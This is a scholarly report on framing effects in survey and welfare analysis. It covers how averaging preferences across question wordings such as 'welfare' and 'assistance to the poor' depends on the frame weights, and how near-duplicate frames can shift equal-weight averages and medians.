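# Weighting frames when averaging preferences, and the problem of duplicated frames

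## Framing effects and the proposal to average over them

A framing effect occurs when people answer the same question differently depending on how it is phrased. Psychologists and survey researchers have collected examples for decades. These effects are a problem for the parts of ethics, welfare economics and democratic theory that start from people's preferences. A planner who wants to give people what they prefer has to know their preferences, which seem to vary with the phrasing. One proposal is to ask under several phrasings and average the results, but the average can depend heavily on how the phrasings are weighted.

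The best-known example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, recounted in Druckman's *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001). Respondents read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group 78% chose the gamble, so support for the certain programme fell from 72% to 22% even though the outcomes and probabilities were the same. These answers violate preference invariance, which requires that preferences not depend on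 arbitrary features of the description or of the procedure for eliciting them.

Scholars use the word "frame" loosely. Druckman quotes seven definitions and finds two uses: some writers mean the words and images a speaker chooses, and others mean how a listener understands the situation. Averaging concerns the speaker's choice, because a surveyor can vary it. In this report, a frame is a way of presenting a question that changes answers without changing the options or their consequences. A framing effect is the difference between the answers given to the same question under two frames.

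Druckman uses the term "equivalency effects" for the effects of logically interchangeable frames, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis effects arise when each frame draws attention to a different consideration. For example, Americans tend to support more spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it means higher taxes. Both are framing effects as long as the policy itself stays the same, but equivalency effects look more arbitrary. It is hard to defend liking a policy better because its author wrote "95% employment", but a person may reasonably care about taxes.

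The notation is short. The frame set is the finite list of frames under which someone elicits a preference, and n is the number of frames on it. For each frame f, v_f is the answer under that frame: one person's utility for an option, say, or the share of a population that supports it. Each frame also has a weight w_f, which is never negative, and the weights add up to one. The frame average is then

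V = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n.

An ordinary opinion poll is the case n = 1.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs the General Social Survey, in which interviewers name a series of national problems and ask whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each. Some of the original wordings were terse ("welfare"), while others included a good outcome ("halting the rising crime rate"). Rasinski's *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* describes experiments that NORC ran in 1984, 1985 and 1986 to test whether such differences in wording affected the answers. NORC used a split ballot, randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the list, so that some heard "welfare" and others "assistance to the poor". Because the assignment was random,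 a large and repeated difference between the groups has to come from the wording.

In Rasinski's figures for 1985, 19.8% of those who heard "welfare" said "too little", compared with 65.2% of those who heard "assistance to the poor". In 1986 the figures were 23.1% and 62.8%. Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, gives the range over the three years as 20–25% for "welfare" and 63–65% for the other wording.

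Rasinski checked whether the effect varied with education and found a difference in 1986, but the effect was large even in the more educated group. Among respondents with at least some college, 23.5% said "too little" for "welfare" and 57.3% for "assistance to the poor", a gap of about 34 points. Among high school graduates, the figures were 18.3% and 64.8%. This suggests that the effect does not come only from people who know or care little about the subject. Rasinski thinks a change of wording alters what comes to mind. He cites an explanation by Tom Smith, also of NORC, that "welfare" calls up wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" calls up people in real need.

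Nor did the effect fade. Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, give the answers to both wordings in 22 surveys, some of which appear here. (Their figures for the 1980s differ from Rasinski's by less than a point.)

| Year | "Too little" on welfare | "Too little" on assistance to the poor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.4% | 63.2% | 38.8 |
| 1985 | 18.9% | 65.8% | 46.9 |
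| 1986 | 23.4% | 63.2% | 39.8 |
| 1996 | 15.3% | 55.1% | 39.8 |
| 2008 | 25.4% | 70.2% | 44.8 |
| 2018 | 23.6% | 73.2% | 49.6 |

In all 22 surveys, the share of respondents who said the government was spending too little was at most 26% for "welfare" and at least 55% for "assistance to the poor". The two wordings therefore gave opposite answers every time about whether most Americans thought spending was too low. The latest pair in the series is from 2018. NORC's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)* lists both wordings among the 2024 questions, but by then NORC was moving from face-to-face interviews to a mixture that includes the web. NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that results since 2021 may differ from earlier ones because of such changes.

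The calculations here use the midpoints of Bartels's ranges, v = 22.5% under "welfare" and v = 64% under "assistance to the poor". Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature raises spending if the combined figure is above 50%. The two percentages come from separate groups, so they don't show how any one person would have answered under the other wording. But if the two groups are alike, at least 41.5% of people would answer differently under the two wordings, and as many as 86.5% could.

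### Bartels's challenge

Bartels, a political scientist, finds nothing in the answers that would settle which of the two figures is public opinion. He regards both wordings as equally legitimate on their face, and as labels for the same set of programmes (a point open to dispute). He argues that citizens have attitudes but not preferences. Their feelings about welfare and about helping the poor are real, but they have no complete and consistent ranking of policies underneath these feelings. If they had one, any reasonable wording should bring it out about equally well.

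Favoring the frame that gives people more to think about doesn't settle which frame is best. Bartels applies this criterion to an experiment from 1950. When interviewers simply asked whether the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters, 36% of respondents said yes. Other respondents first had to say whether Russia should let in American reporters, and 73% of them then said yes to the Communist ones. Bartels suspects that most observers would trust the 73% more, because those respondents had reciprocity in mind. But then a question that raised a further consideration would be better still, and nobody can raise all of them, so someone must still decide which selection is best. The criterion hardly applies to "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", because one phrase replaces the other instead of adding a consideration to it.

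Framing effects also arise in real votes. In 1997 Houston held a referendum on its affirmative action programmes. After a fight over the wording, the city council dropped a version about banning discrimination and "preferential treatment" and instead asked voters whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, which had the same legal effect. Voters rejected the ban by 55% to 45%, though polls had indicated that they would pass it under the earlier wording. If the polls were right, the council's choice of wording decided the outcome. Bartels concludes that democratic theory needs an argument for why one frame is a more appropriate basis for choice than another. He doubts that deliberation can replace such an argument, because he sees little reason to think that a few days of discussion with experts and moderators would reconcile people's attitudes to "welfare" and to "assistance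 to the poor".

Bartels wants a reason to prefer one frame, but averaging seems to avoid the need for one, because it can count every frame on the list. It also fits his diagnosis fairly well. If the answers under each wording express a real attitude, discarding either set means discarding something people think. Druckman's review of the evidence gives the idea some further support. He finds isolated cases of incompetence but concludes that citizens generally handle frames sensibly, in which case their answers under each frame deserve some attention.

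The reply is incomplete, however, and the working values show where. Let w be the weight on "welfare", so that "assistance to the poor" gets 1 − w. Then

V = 22.5w + 64(1 − w) = 64 − 41.5w.

Equal weights (w = 1/2) give an average of 43.25%, and the legislature leaves spending alone. A weight of one quarter on "welfare" gives about 53.6%, and spending goes up. The decision changes at w = 14/41.5, or roughly 0.34. (On the 2018 figures it changes at about 0.47, and equal weights give 48.4%, just short of the threshold.) As w rises from 0 to 1, the average falls continuously from 64% to 22.5%, and each endpoint is the answer under a single frame. Choosing one frame is therefore a special case of choosing weights. Anyone who can't say which frame is right has, so far, no better grounds for a weight of one half than for one quarter, so Bartels's challenge applies to the weights as well as to the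 frames.

### Three rules, and the problem of duplicates

Equal weighting gives each of the n listed frames a weight of 1/n. A surveyor needs only the list and the answers to apply this rule.

Discourse-frequency weights reflect how often people use each frame in public. A frame's weight is its share of all the framed statements on the issue in a chosen body of text or speech, such as a year of newspaper articles or parliamentary debates. If, hypothetically, three quarters of those statements used "welfare" and one quarter used "assistance to the poor", the frame average would be about 32.9%.

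A worst-frame rule, or maxmin, needs no weights. It scores each option by its value in the frame where it does worst, then selects the option with the highest score. On the working values, more spending would score 22.5%, its support under "welfare", and the 64% would not affect its score. Whether more spending wins then depends on how the alternatives score in their own worst frames.

Each of these rules needs a list of frames, which somebody has to draw up and can easily extend. In 1984 NORC also tried the wording "caring for the poor", and Rasinski reports that 69.6% of the respondents who heard it said "too little", against 64.1% for "assistance to the poor". The difference is statistically significant but small beside the gap of some forty points between "assistance to the poor" and "welfare", and the two phrases about the poor present the issue in much the same way. "Caring for the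 poor" is a plausible near-duplicate, meaning an added frame that lies within a small distance of a listed one on a stated measure of similarity. (An exact duplicate would produce the same answers as a listed frame from every person about every option.) Another candidate is the wording about helping those in need in AP-NORC's *Many Believe Poverty and Homelessness Are Increasing* (2025), which reports that 54% of Americans think the government spends too little on this. Under equal weights, adding "caring for the poor" to the original pair cuts the weight on "welfare" from a half to a third, which raises the average although the new wording adds little information. Someone who wanted a higher figure could keep adding such phrases. The duplication problem is to say how a rule for combining frames should respond to these additions, and to find a rule that responds that way.

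## What a weight on a frame could mean

Whether a near-duplicate such as "caring for the poor" deserves any weight of its own depends on what the weights stand for. Welfare economists face a similar question when they combine different people's interests, often using a social welfare function that multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds up the results. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, apply this method to a single person. Frames take the place of different people, and a benevolent planner chooses a policy for someone whose preferences change with the frame.

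Write x ≥_f y when the person likes option x at least as much as option y under frame f, and x ≥* y when x is at least as good a choice for that person. The model then has three core assumptions:

- Under each frame f, the preference ≥_f is complete (it ranks any two options) and transitive (if x ≥_f y and y ≥_f z, then x ≥_f z).
- The true preference ≥* exists, and it is also complete and transitive.
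- Some frame f* in the frame set reveals it: x ≥_f* y exactly when x ≥* y, whichever frame the person happens to be deciding in.

The last assumption implies that the true preference stays the same from frame to frame. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, distinguish the principle that a person's welfare does not depend on the context of choice from consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's choices show what is better for them in every context. These principles conflict when choices vary with the context. Naik and Reck give up consumer sovereignty, so they have to say that a person who reverses a choice from one frame to another made a mistake in one of them.

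The assumption of consistency within frames also narrows the analysis, mainly by excluding cases of limited attention, in which someone picks x because they never noticed y. Such a person might pick x under every frame and still prefer y.

### Ranking options only when every frame agrees

These assumptions support one rule that needs no weights. If x ≥_f y under every frame f, then it holds under f*, whichever frame that is, so x ≥* y. Naik and Reck call this unanimity across frames BR-dominance, after Bernheim and Rangel (2008). *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the 2008 paper, uses a slightly different version in which, roughly, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel don't appeal to a true preference. They hold that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, and that a planner should accept the ambiguity where choices conflict.

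Adding any number of exact duplicates of a frame can't affect unanimity. Each copy ranks every pair of options as the original does, so the frames on the longer list agree about a pair exactly when those on the shorter list did. A near-duplicate can break an agreement among the other frames but can't reverse it. If its utilities lie within ε of those under a listed frame f, it can break an agreement about x and y only if the utilities of x and y under f differ by at most 2ε.

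Unanimity gives no ranking when frames disagree, and those are the cases that made averaging attractive. It can't rank more spending against less for anyone who would answer differently about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Naik and Reck attribute to Benkert and Netzer the complaint that this incompleteness limits what a planner can learn from choices about the best policy.

More observations don't always reveal what a person prefers. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, describe a person who likes c best, followed by a, b and d, but who is satisfied with either of the top two and takes whichever appears first. A planner could watch this person choose under every possible order and still not know whether they prefer a or c.

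In another of their examples, the frame is the first page of a search engine's results, which has room for two of the four options. The person looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available. With a and b on the first page, they choose as if they ranked the options a, b, c, d. With a and d there, the apparent ranking is a, d, c, b. A planner who knows how the person searches can infer from the two rankings that a and c are the best two options. But unanimity over these two frames puts a above c, although the person prefers c. The set lacks the frame that would reveal this, with a and c on the first page. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a ranks first in both frames and so in every average of them. Someone worried about duplicates therefore has a reason to prune the list of frames, but pruning too much could remove a frame needed to reveal a preference.

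### From unanimity to a weighted sum

To rank options when frames disagree, the planner needs more than unanimity. Naik and Reck require the ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous (a tiny change in an option can't overturn a strict ranking) and to respect unanimity. They also assume that there is some good, such as money, that the person always wants more of under every frame. They then adapt an argument that Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made about social welfare.

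Suppose x and y are equally good under every frame, and the planner nevertheless ranks x above y. Add a little money to y and call the result y⁺. If the sum is small enough, continuity keeps x above y⁺. But the person now prefers y⁺ to x under every frame, so unanimity requires the planner to rank y⁺ at least as high as x, which is a contradiction. The planner must therefore be indifferent between any two options that have the same utility in each frame. It follows that the frame-by-frame utilities contain everything the planner needs:

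V(x) = W(u_1(x), u_2(x), …, u_n(x)),

where u_f(x) is the utility of x under frame f, and W is a continuous function that never falls when one of these utilities rises.

Completeness rules out leaving conflicts unresolved, as Bernheim and Rangel are prepared to do. Transitivity rules out deciding each pair of options by a majority of frames. If three frames rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Continuity means that the planner can't follow one frame absolutely and consult the others only to break ties. Unanimity rules out values that aren't reflected in the person's preferences under any frame. For example, a planner who favors options for being traditional will sometimes overrule a preference that the person holds under every frame.

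These requirements still allow many choices of W, including the minimum, maximum, median or a weighted sum of the utilities. The argument also concerns a fixed set of frames. Adding a frame gives W another input, and none of the requirements connects the new function to the old one. They therefore permit both a rule that ignores duplicates and a rule that lets duplicates dominate the result.

The weighted sum needs an independence axiom. Naik and Reck ask the planner to compare "intrapersonal lotteries", each of which pairs an option with a set of weights on the frames. If the planner prefers one lottery to another, then mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions must not reverse the preference. They also strengthen unanimity, so that an improvement under a frame with positive weight, with no loss under any other, makes the lottery strictly better. The expected utility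 theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then applies, with frames in place of uncertain states of the world, and gives

V(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + w_2 u_2(x) + … + w_n u_n(x).

This is the frame average, with one person's utilities in place of poll percentages. Independence prevents the contribution of one frame from depending on the utilities under the others, so the planner can't add a bonus for agreement. (A worst-frame rule violates it, and Naik and Reck reach that rule by weakening the axiom.)

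The planner's choice of utility function can also introduce a dislike of disagreement between frames. Suppose policy A is worth $100 to the person under both of two equally weighted frames, while policy B is worth $180 under one and $20 under the other. Both policies average $100. If the planner takes utility to be the square root of the dollar value, A averages 10 and B about 8.9. Naik and Reck call this paternalistic risk aversion. In their approximation, it lowers an option's value in proportion to the variance of its dollar value across frames.

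The planner has to supply the weights for this theorem. The axioms justify adding up weighted utilities, but they are equally compatible with a weight of one half or one quarter on "welfare".

### Probabilities, judgments and parameters

Naik and Reck offer several interpretations of the weights. On the probability reading, w_f is the probability, given what the planner knows, that f is the frame that reveals the true preference. On the judgment reading, w_f expresses a philosophical view about how much the preferences formed under f should count. A planner might give a calm description more weight than an alarming one without thinking that either is the "right" frame. The right response to a duplicated frame may depend on which reading the planner adopts, even though the formula is the same.

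If a frame's weight is the probability that it reveals the true preference, the response to duplication is fairly clear. Suppose a planner gives "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" a probability of one half each, and then someone adds a duplicate of the latter. If one copy reveals the true preference, so does the other. Adding the copy gives the planner no evidence about which preference is true, so the two copies together should keep the probability of one half, however it is divided between them.

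The analogy between frames and people is useful for the mathematics, but it fails here. In *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian observe that uncertainty about value is formally comparable to uncertainty about who one will be in the "original position", an imagined standpoint from which people choose without knowing their own future values. But while a social welfare function normally counts two people with identical tastes separately, two wordings that produce identical answers don't double anyone's stake in the outcome. Naik and Reck write that anonymity, the requirement that everyone count equally, isn't a useful assumption for frames in general because there is no objective population of frames to apply it to. They use it only in a special case, for the successive selves of a person who favours the present.

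The judgment reading does less to settle how duplicated frames should be treated. If the planner is weighing different views of the person's welfare, a second wording that brings out the same view should add no weight, but it might add some if the planner thinks that every phrase in public use has some standing of its own. The second position needs an argument, which the axioms don't supply.

Weights can also be read as setting the value of a parameter, in which case the truth may lie between the frames. For example, an employee tends to stay with a default pension plan, as if switching cost $500. Under one frame the cost is real, and under the other it is a bias that the planner should ignore. A weight of 0.3 on the first frame then means that 30% of the apparent cost, or $150, is real. The frames are the corners of a range of possible preferences, and the weights give a position within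 that range. This works only if utility changes linearly with the parameter, which Naik and Reck concede is arguably a strong restriction, though a common one in applied work. Their construction also drops any frame that is a mixture of others on the list. An exact duplicate is a trivial mixture, so it adds no new corner.

### Estimating weights from informed and consistent choosers

On the parameter reading, a planner can estimate weights from data by using well-informed people as a guide to what others would choose if they were unbiased. Economists call this the "counterfactual normative consumer" approach. Naik and Reck's simplified version assumes that an expert's choices reveal the expert's true preference and don't vary with the frame, that the planner observes those choices under at least one frame, and that the expert and the ordinary person have the same true preference.

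Suppose an ordinary person values a product at $10 under one frame and $4 under another, and a comparable expert values it at $5.20. If w is the weight on the first frame, then 10w + 4(1 − w) = 5.2, so w = 0.2. The planner can then use this weight to evaluate other options involving the same bias. If someone adds a duplicate of the first frame, the expert's valuation fixes the total weight on the two copies at 0.2, so the average stays at $5.20.

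The assumptions can fail in several ways, which Naik and Reck illustrate with research on sugary drinks. There, the experts know the health risks well, report no self-control problems and show no bias towards the present in a survey. But perhaps they understate their self-control problems. Perhaps they learned about the risks because they care unusually much about health, in which case they would drink less soda than other people even if everybody were equally informed. Or the pleasure of acting on impulse might be part of what is good for ordinary people, in which case the behavior of experts who don't act on impulse is no guide to what is good for everyone else. That last worry is philosophical, so a larger sample wouldn't resolve it. Naik and Reck conclude that every method of estimating weights requires untestable normative judgments.

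They also mention inferring weights from existing policies. A planner who sets an unattractive default to make people choose actively behaves as if the cost of opting out had almost no weight. On the judgment reading, this method can tell us about weights, but it only recovers the policymaker's own judgment, which may be bad.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices between two options under two frames. They use the people who would choose the same option under both frames, the consistent choosers, as their guide, so they don't need a prior list of experts. A researcher usually sees each person under only one frame and so can't tell who the consistent choosers are. Goldin and Reck assume that the frame doesn't affect which option people truly prefer, that assignment to frames is as good as random, that consistent choosers choose what they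 prefer, and that the frame never pushes people in opposite directions. Let a be the share who choose an option under the less favourable frame and b the share who choose it under the more favourable one. Then the share who would always choose it is a, the share who never would is 1 − b, and the share who switch is b − a. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer the option is a / (a + 1 − b).

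It takes one more step to get from here to a weight. If a fraction q of the switchers truly prefer the option, the share of the whole population who prefer it is

a + q(b − a) = (1 − q)a + qb.

This is a frame average with weight q on the more favourable frame. In this setting, the weight is the proportion of switchers for whom that frame gives the right answer, or equivalently the probability that it gives the right answer for a switcher picked at random.

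Goldin and Reck apply their method to an American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% took part, and afterwards 85.9% did. The consistent choosers therefore made up 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them preferred to enrol. Estimating what the switchers preferred requires further assumptions. The table gives Goldin and Reck's estimates, with equal weights added for comparison.

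| Assumption about the switchers | Switchers who prefer to enrol (q) | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| They resemble consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They resemble consistent choosers of the same income, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Apart from these traits, people switch only because little is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 67.5% |

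The second and third rows depart slightly from the formula because Goldin and Reck estimate them group by group. The figure in the first row is probably too high. Groups with more consistent choosers also had more people who preferred to enrol, which suggests that switchers were less keen on the plan. Still, a majority favours enrolling in every row, so the choice of weights makes little difference here.

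The method works less well for spending on the poor. If we treat the survey answers as choices and make the same assumptions, 58.5% of people would be consistent, and 38.5% of those would say "too little". If the switchers resembled them, the weight on "assistance to the poor" would be 0.385 and the frame average would be 38.5%, below the 50% threshold. But nothing in the polls shows that they do, and for q above about 0.66 spending goes up. If some people respond to the wording in the opposite way from the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 86.5%. And if people reasonably take "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" to mean different programmes, the method doesn't apply.

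Weighting two frames equally counts each switcher as half a supporter. Goldin and Reck note that in a referendum, randomising evenly between two wordings moves the vote share towards one half, which can change the result when a proposal needs a supermajority. They suggest that if switchers have no preference worth counting, it may be best to look only at the consistent voters. Adding an exact duplicate of a frame wouldn't change the result of that method, since the same people would remain consistent.

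### Comparing utilities across frames

A preference within a frame fixes only the order of the options, and many sets of numbers fit the same order. Suppose a person prefers x to y under frame A, with utilities 1 and 0, and prefers y to x under frame B, with utilities 2 and 0. With equal weights, y wins by 1 to 0.5. Multiplying the utilities under A by three leaves the person's preferences under A unchanged, but x then wins by 1.5 to 1. Tripling the scale of a frame has the same effect as tripling its weight relative to the others, so saying that two frames have equal weights means little until someone has fixed the units. Naik and Reck's theorem guarantees that suitable units exist for a planner who obeys the axioms, but doesn't identify them.

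A poll settles the matter by stipulation, since each "too little" answer counts as one whichever wording produced it. Someone who mildly favours more "assistance to the poor" but strongly opposes more "welfare" counts as half a supporter if the two wordings are weighted equally.

Money is a less arbitrary unit. Economists often measure the value of an option by its equivalent variation, the sum of money that would make a person in some baseline situation as well off as the option would. Naik and Reck work out when a planner can use this measure to represent preferences within each frame. More money must always be better, small changes in money must not cause jumps in welfare, and some sum must be large enough to offset any difference between options. Even the first condition can fail, because a person with an addiction might spend any extra money on a drug that is bad for them by their true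 preference.

Comparing the sums across frames requires two further conditions. In the baseline situation, the person must have the same utility under every frame, and a given amount of money must raise that utility equally. The planner still has to decide how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the sums grow. These conditions are plausible in some models. For example, an employee whose default plan is already the one they want doesn't need to opt out, so it doesn't matter whether the cost of opting out is real, and this situation can serve as the baseline. The conditions are less certain for emphasis frames. Wording that dwells on taxes might well change how much a person cares about money itself, and then a dollar would not add the same utility under every frame.

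Naik and Reck also consider asking how the person would gamble between frames, much as John Harsanyi based comparisons between people on choices behind a veil of ignorance. But some framing effects are themselves departures from expected utility theory. If those departures might belong to the person's true preference, using a method that assumes the theory prejudges whether they do. Naik and Reck claim only that the problem is very similar to the old one of comparing different people's welfare, not that they have solved it. That seems right, but anyone who thinks the old problem has no solution will have similar doubts about this one.

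### Whether there is a true preference

The other premise in doubt is that a true preference exists at all. Many psychologists think that people construct their preferences when they have to choose, and Bartels's claim that citizens have attitudes but not preferences is close to this. Experimental evidence also suggests that people sometimes can't rank their options. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) gave people choices under uncertainty and tested whether broad classes of complete preferences could account for what they chose. When choices departed from expected utility theory, even flexible models often couldn't account for them. The experiment concerned risky options, not wordings. But if preferences are often incomplete, that is a problem for both the true preference ≥* and the assumption that people can rank every pair of options within a single frame.

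Naik and Reck reply that the objection is strongest against a planner who claims to know the true preference, while they assume only that there is one. Leaving it unknown lets them study how the best policy depends on disagreements about it. They accept that it may be unknowable, in which case a planner may have no single set of weights to use. They add that a frame is hard to define without a true preference, because a frame is supposed to affect choices but not well-being.

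This reply addresses the worry that we don't know which frame is right, but the psychologists' worry is that no frame is right. If none is, the probability reading has nothing to assign probabilities to, and an expert's choices can't reveal where in the range the ordinary person's true preference lies. The point about definitions is also weaker than it looks, since one can define a frame by the options and consequences it leaves unchanged, without mentioning a true preference.

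Much of the framework still holds without a true preference, however. The argument for a function of the frame-by-frame utilities uses consistency within frames and the requirements on the planner's own ranking, but doesn't use ≥*. Unanimity then needs another defence, such as Bernheim and Rangel's respect for choice. Naik and Reck reintroduce the true preference for the weighted sum, because standard theories of choice under uncertainty suppose that exactly one state is the true one. A planner who doesn't believe in a true preference could still adopt the independence axiom as a principle for balancing a person's conflicting views. The weights would then be moral judgments, and the planner would need a moral reason to give two near-identical wordings twice the weight of one.

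## Equal weights and how duplicates shift the average

A planner with no reason to favour one frame over another may decide to treat them all alike. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- Nobody knows that any frame on the list reveals the person's preferences better, or deserves more respect, than the others.
- If nothing favours one item over another, the two should get the same weight.
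- The items to weigh are the frames on the list.

It follows that each of the n listed frames gets a weight of 1/n. The first premise can fail, as in Goldin and Reck's pension study, where the consistent choosers gave some reason to trust one frame more than the other. But Bartels found no reason to favor either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", so the premise is at least plausible for the survey example.

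The second premise can be defended in several ways. If a weight is the probability that a frame reveals the true preference, the premise is an instance of the principle of indifference, which assigns probability 1/n to each of n possibilities when exactly one is true and the evidence favours none of them. The principle of maximum entropy leads to the same weights. Entropy, −Σ w_f log₂ w_f, measures how much uncertainty a set of weights expresses. Two weights of one half have an entropy of 1 bit, while weights of one quarter and three quarters have about 0.81. Equal weights always have the highest entropy, so someone who wants the weights to express no information beyond the list itself will choose them.

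If weights are moral judgments, the natural defence of equal weights is anonymity. Applied to frames, anonymity requires that an option keep the same value when its utilities under two frames f and g are swapped. Swapping them changes the weighted sum by (w_f − w_g)(u_g − u_f), which is zero for all possible utilities only if w_f = w_g.

Equal weights also have a statistical defence, which treats the answer under each frame as a noisy measurement of one true value. Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu, in *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training*, study a similar problem, in which several computer programs or human experts score options whose real value nobody can observe. If the errors are independent and come from the same normal distribution, the best rule is to choose the option with the highest average score. This result strongly supports equal weights, but duplicates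 violate the independence condition because two copies of a frame make the same error.

### A case with a natural count

Equal weights are most convincing where something other than the list fixes the number of frames. Naik and Reck describe such a case in their analysis of present focus, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. The options are plans for consumption over a lifetime of T periods, and a frame is the moment from which the person judges a plan. The "self" in each period counts enjoyment in that period in full and multiplies enjoyment in every other period by a number β below 1. Every self also applies an ordinary discount factor δ. Another self, in period 0, judges the plans before any consumption takes place, so it has no present to favour. Many economists judge welfare by this self's ranking, which they call the long-run view.

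Suppose each self from period 1 to period T has the same weight c, and the period-0 self has whatever weight remains. Exactly one self counts enjoyment in a given period in full, and the rest multiply it by β. The combined multiplier is therefore β + c(1 − β) for every period, and

V(x) = [β + c(1 − β)] × Σ δ^t μ(x_t),

where μ(x_t) is enjoyment in period t and the sum runs over all T periods. The expression in square brackets is the same for every plan, so it can't affect the ranking. Equal weights thus give the long-run view, and they do so without the assumption that present focus is a mistake.

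In a small example with two periods, β = 1/2 and no ordinary discounting, plan A gives 10 units of enjoyment in period 1 and none in period 2, and plan B gives 4 and then 8. The period-1 self values A at 10 and B at 8, so it prefers A. The period-2 self values A at 5 and B at 10. When the two selves' values are averaged, B has the higher average, 9 against 7.5 for A. The period-0 self also prefers B, valuing A at 5 and B at 6.

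The result depends on β being constant. Naik and Reck note that if people are present-focused only when young, the planner has to decide how much that preference matters. The model also gives each self preferences about past consumption, which they admit is philosophically confusing.

Duplicates could change even this result. Two extra copies of the period-1 self would raise the average for A to 8.75 and lower the average for B to 8.5. But there is only one period 1, so nobody has a reason to list its self three times. Dividing period 1 into shorter periods wouldn't cause the same problem, because each new self would favour only its own part. The calendar doesn't fix the number of wordings as it does the number of periods.

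### The partition problem

The third premise makes the weights depend on how we divide up the possibilities. This is an old objection to the principle of indifference. John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name, illustrated it with countries. Suppose a man comes from either France or the British Isles, and we have no evidence about which. If we list the possibilities as France and the British Isles, France gets a probability of one half. If we list them as France, Great Britain and Ireland, France gets one third, even though we know no more about the man.

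"Welfare" loses weight in the same way when "caring for the poor" joins the list, falling from one half to one third. Keeping "welfare" at one half and giving each phrase about the poor one quarter would avoid this, but maximum entropy rules out those weights because their entropy is 1.5 bits, against 1.58 for three equal weights. Anonymity also rules them out.

A defender of equal weights can reply that the principle applies only to possibilities that exclude each other, so the planner should merge exact duplicates before counting. This works for exact duplicates but fails as soon as the copies differ. If the new wording reverses the person's ranking of just two closely matched options, the two frames express different preferences, and at most one can be the true one. Under the principle, the planner must then count them separately, so a trivial difference raises their combined weight from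 one half to two thirds.

### How far copies move the average

Let m be the average of n equally weighted frames, and suppose someone adds k exact duplicates of frame j. The old answers sum to nm and the copies add kv_j, so the new average is

m′ = (nm + kv_j) / (n + k) = m + [k / (n + k)] × (v_j − m).

Adding k copies of frame j to n equally weighted frames moves the average a fraction k/(n + k) of the way from its original value to v_j. Each copy moves it less than the one before, but enough copies bring it arbitrarily close to v_j.

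To raise the average to a threshold t that lies between m and v_j, someone needs

k ≥ n(t − m) / (v_j − t).

In the survey example, n = 2, m = 43.25%, t = 50% and v_j = 64%, the support under "assistance to the poor". The formula gives 2 × 6.75/14, or about 0.96, so a single copy is enough. It raises the average to 50.2%, and spending goes up. Two copies raise the average to 53.6%, and eight raise it to 59.9%. Opponents can respond by adding copies of "welfare". Adding one copy to the original pair lowers the average to 36.3%, and adding one copy of each wording leaves it at 43.25%.

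Real near-duplicates also add some information, and the formula helps separate this effect from that of duplication. For the 1984 survey, Smith and Son report 24.4% for "welfare", and Rasinski reports 64.1% for "assistance to the poor" and 69.6% for "caring for the poor". The first two figures average 44.3%, and all three average 52.7%. An exact copy of "assistance to the poor" would have raised the average to 50.9%. So about 6.6 points of the 8.5-point rise come from counting much the same frame twice, and only 1.8 come from the difference between the two phrases about the poor.

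A longer list reduces the effect of a single copy, which moves the average by (v_j − m)/(n + 1), but adding copies in proportion to the list's length still shifts the average just as much. With 20 frames and the same average, someone would need ten copies instead of one to pass 50%. Ten copies are more conspicuous, but they aren't hard to produce by rewording a phrase.

The same arithmetic applies when the planner compares options. Suppose option x trails option y by g on average but leads it by d under frame j. The total deficit of x across the n frames is ng, and each added copy of j reduces it by d, so x overtakes y once the number of added copies, k, exceeds ng/d. If an option comes first under even one frame, enough copies of that frame will make it come first overall. The only firm limit is that no number of copies can put x above y if y does better under every frame.

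### Medians and trimmed means

The median, which statisticians often use to limit the effect of a few extreme values, is a poor defence against duplicates. Delemazure and colleagues give the example of three algorithms, two of which are clones that always return the same score. The median is always the clones' score, so the third algorithm has no influence. In the survey example, the original pair has a median of 43.25%, halfway between the two answers. With one copy of "assistance to the poor", the answers are 22.5%, 64% and 64%, and the median rises to 64%. The same copy raises the mean by about seven points.

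On the statistical view of frames, we can calculate how much duplication reduces accuracy. Suppose each algorithm's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of the two distinct algorithms are independent. The average of those two has an error variance of 0.5. Adding the clone raises this to 5/9, or about 0.56. The median of the three has an error variance of 1, the same as a single algorithm.

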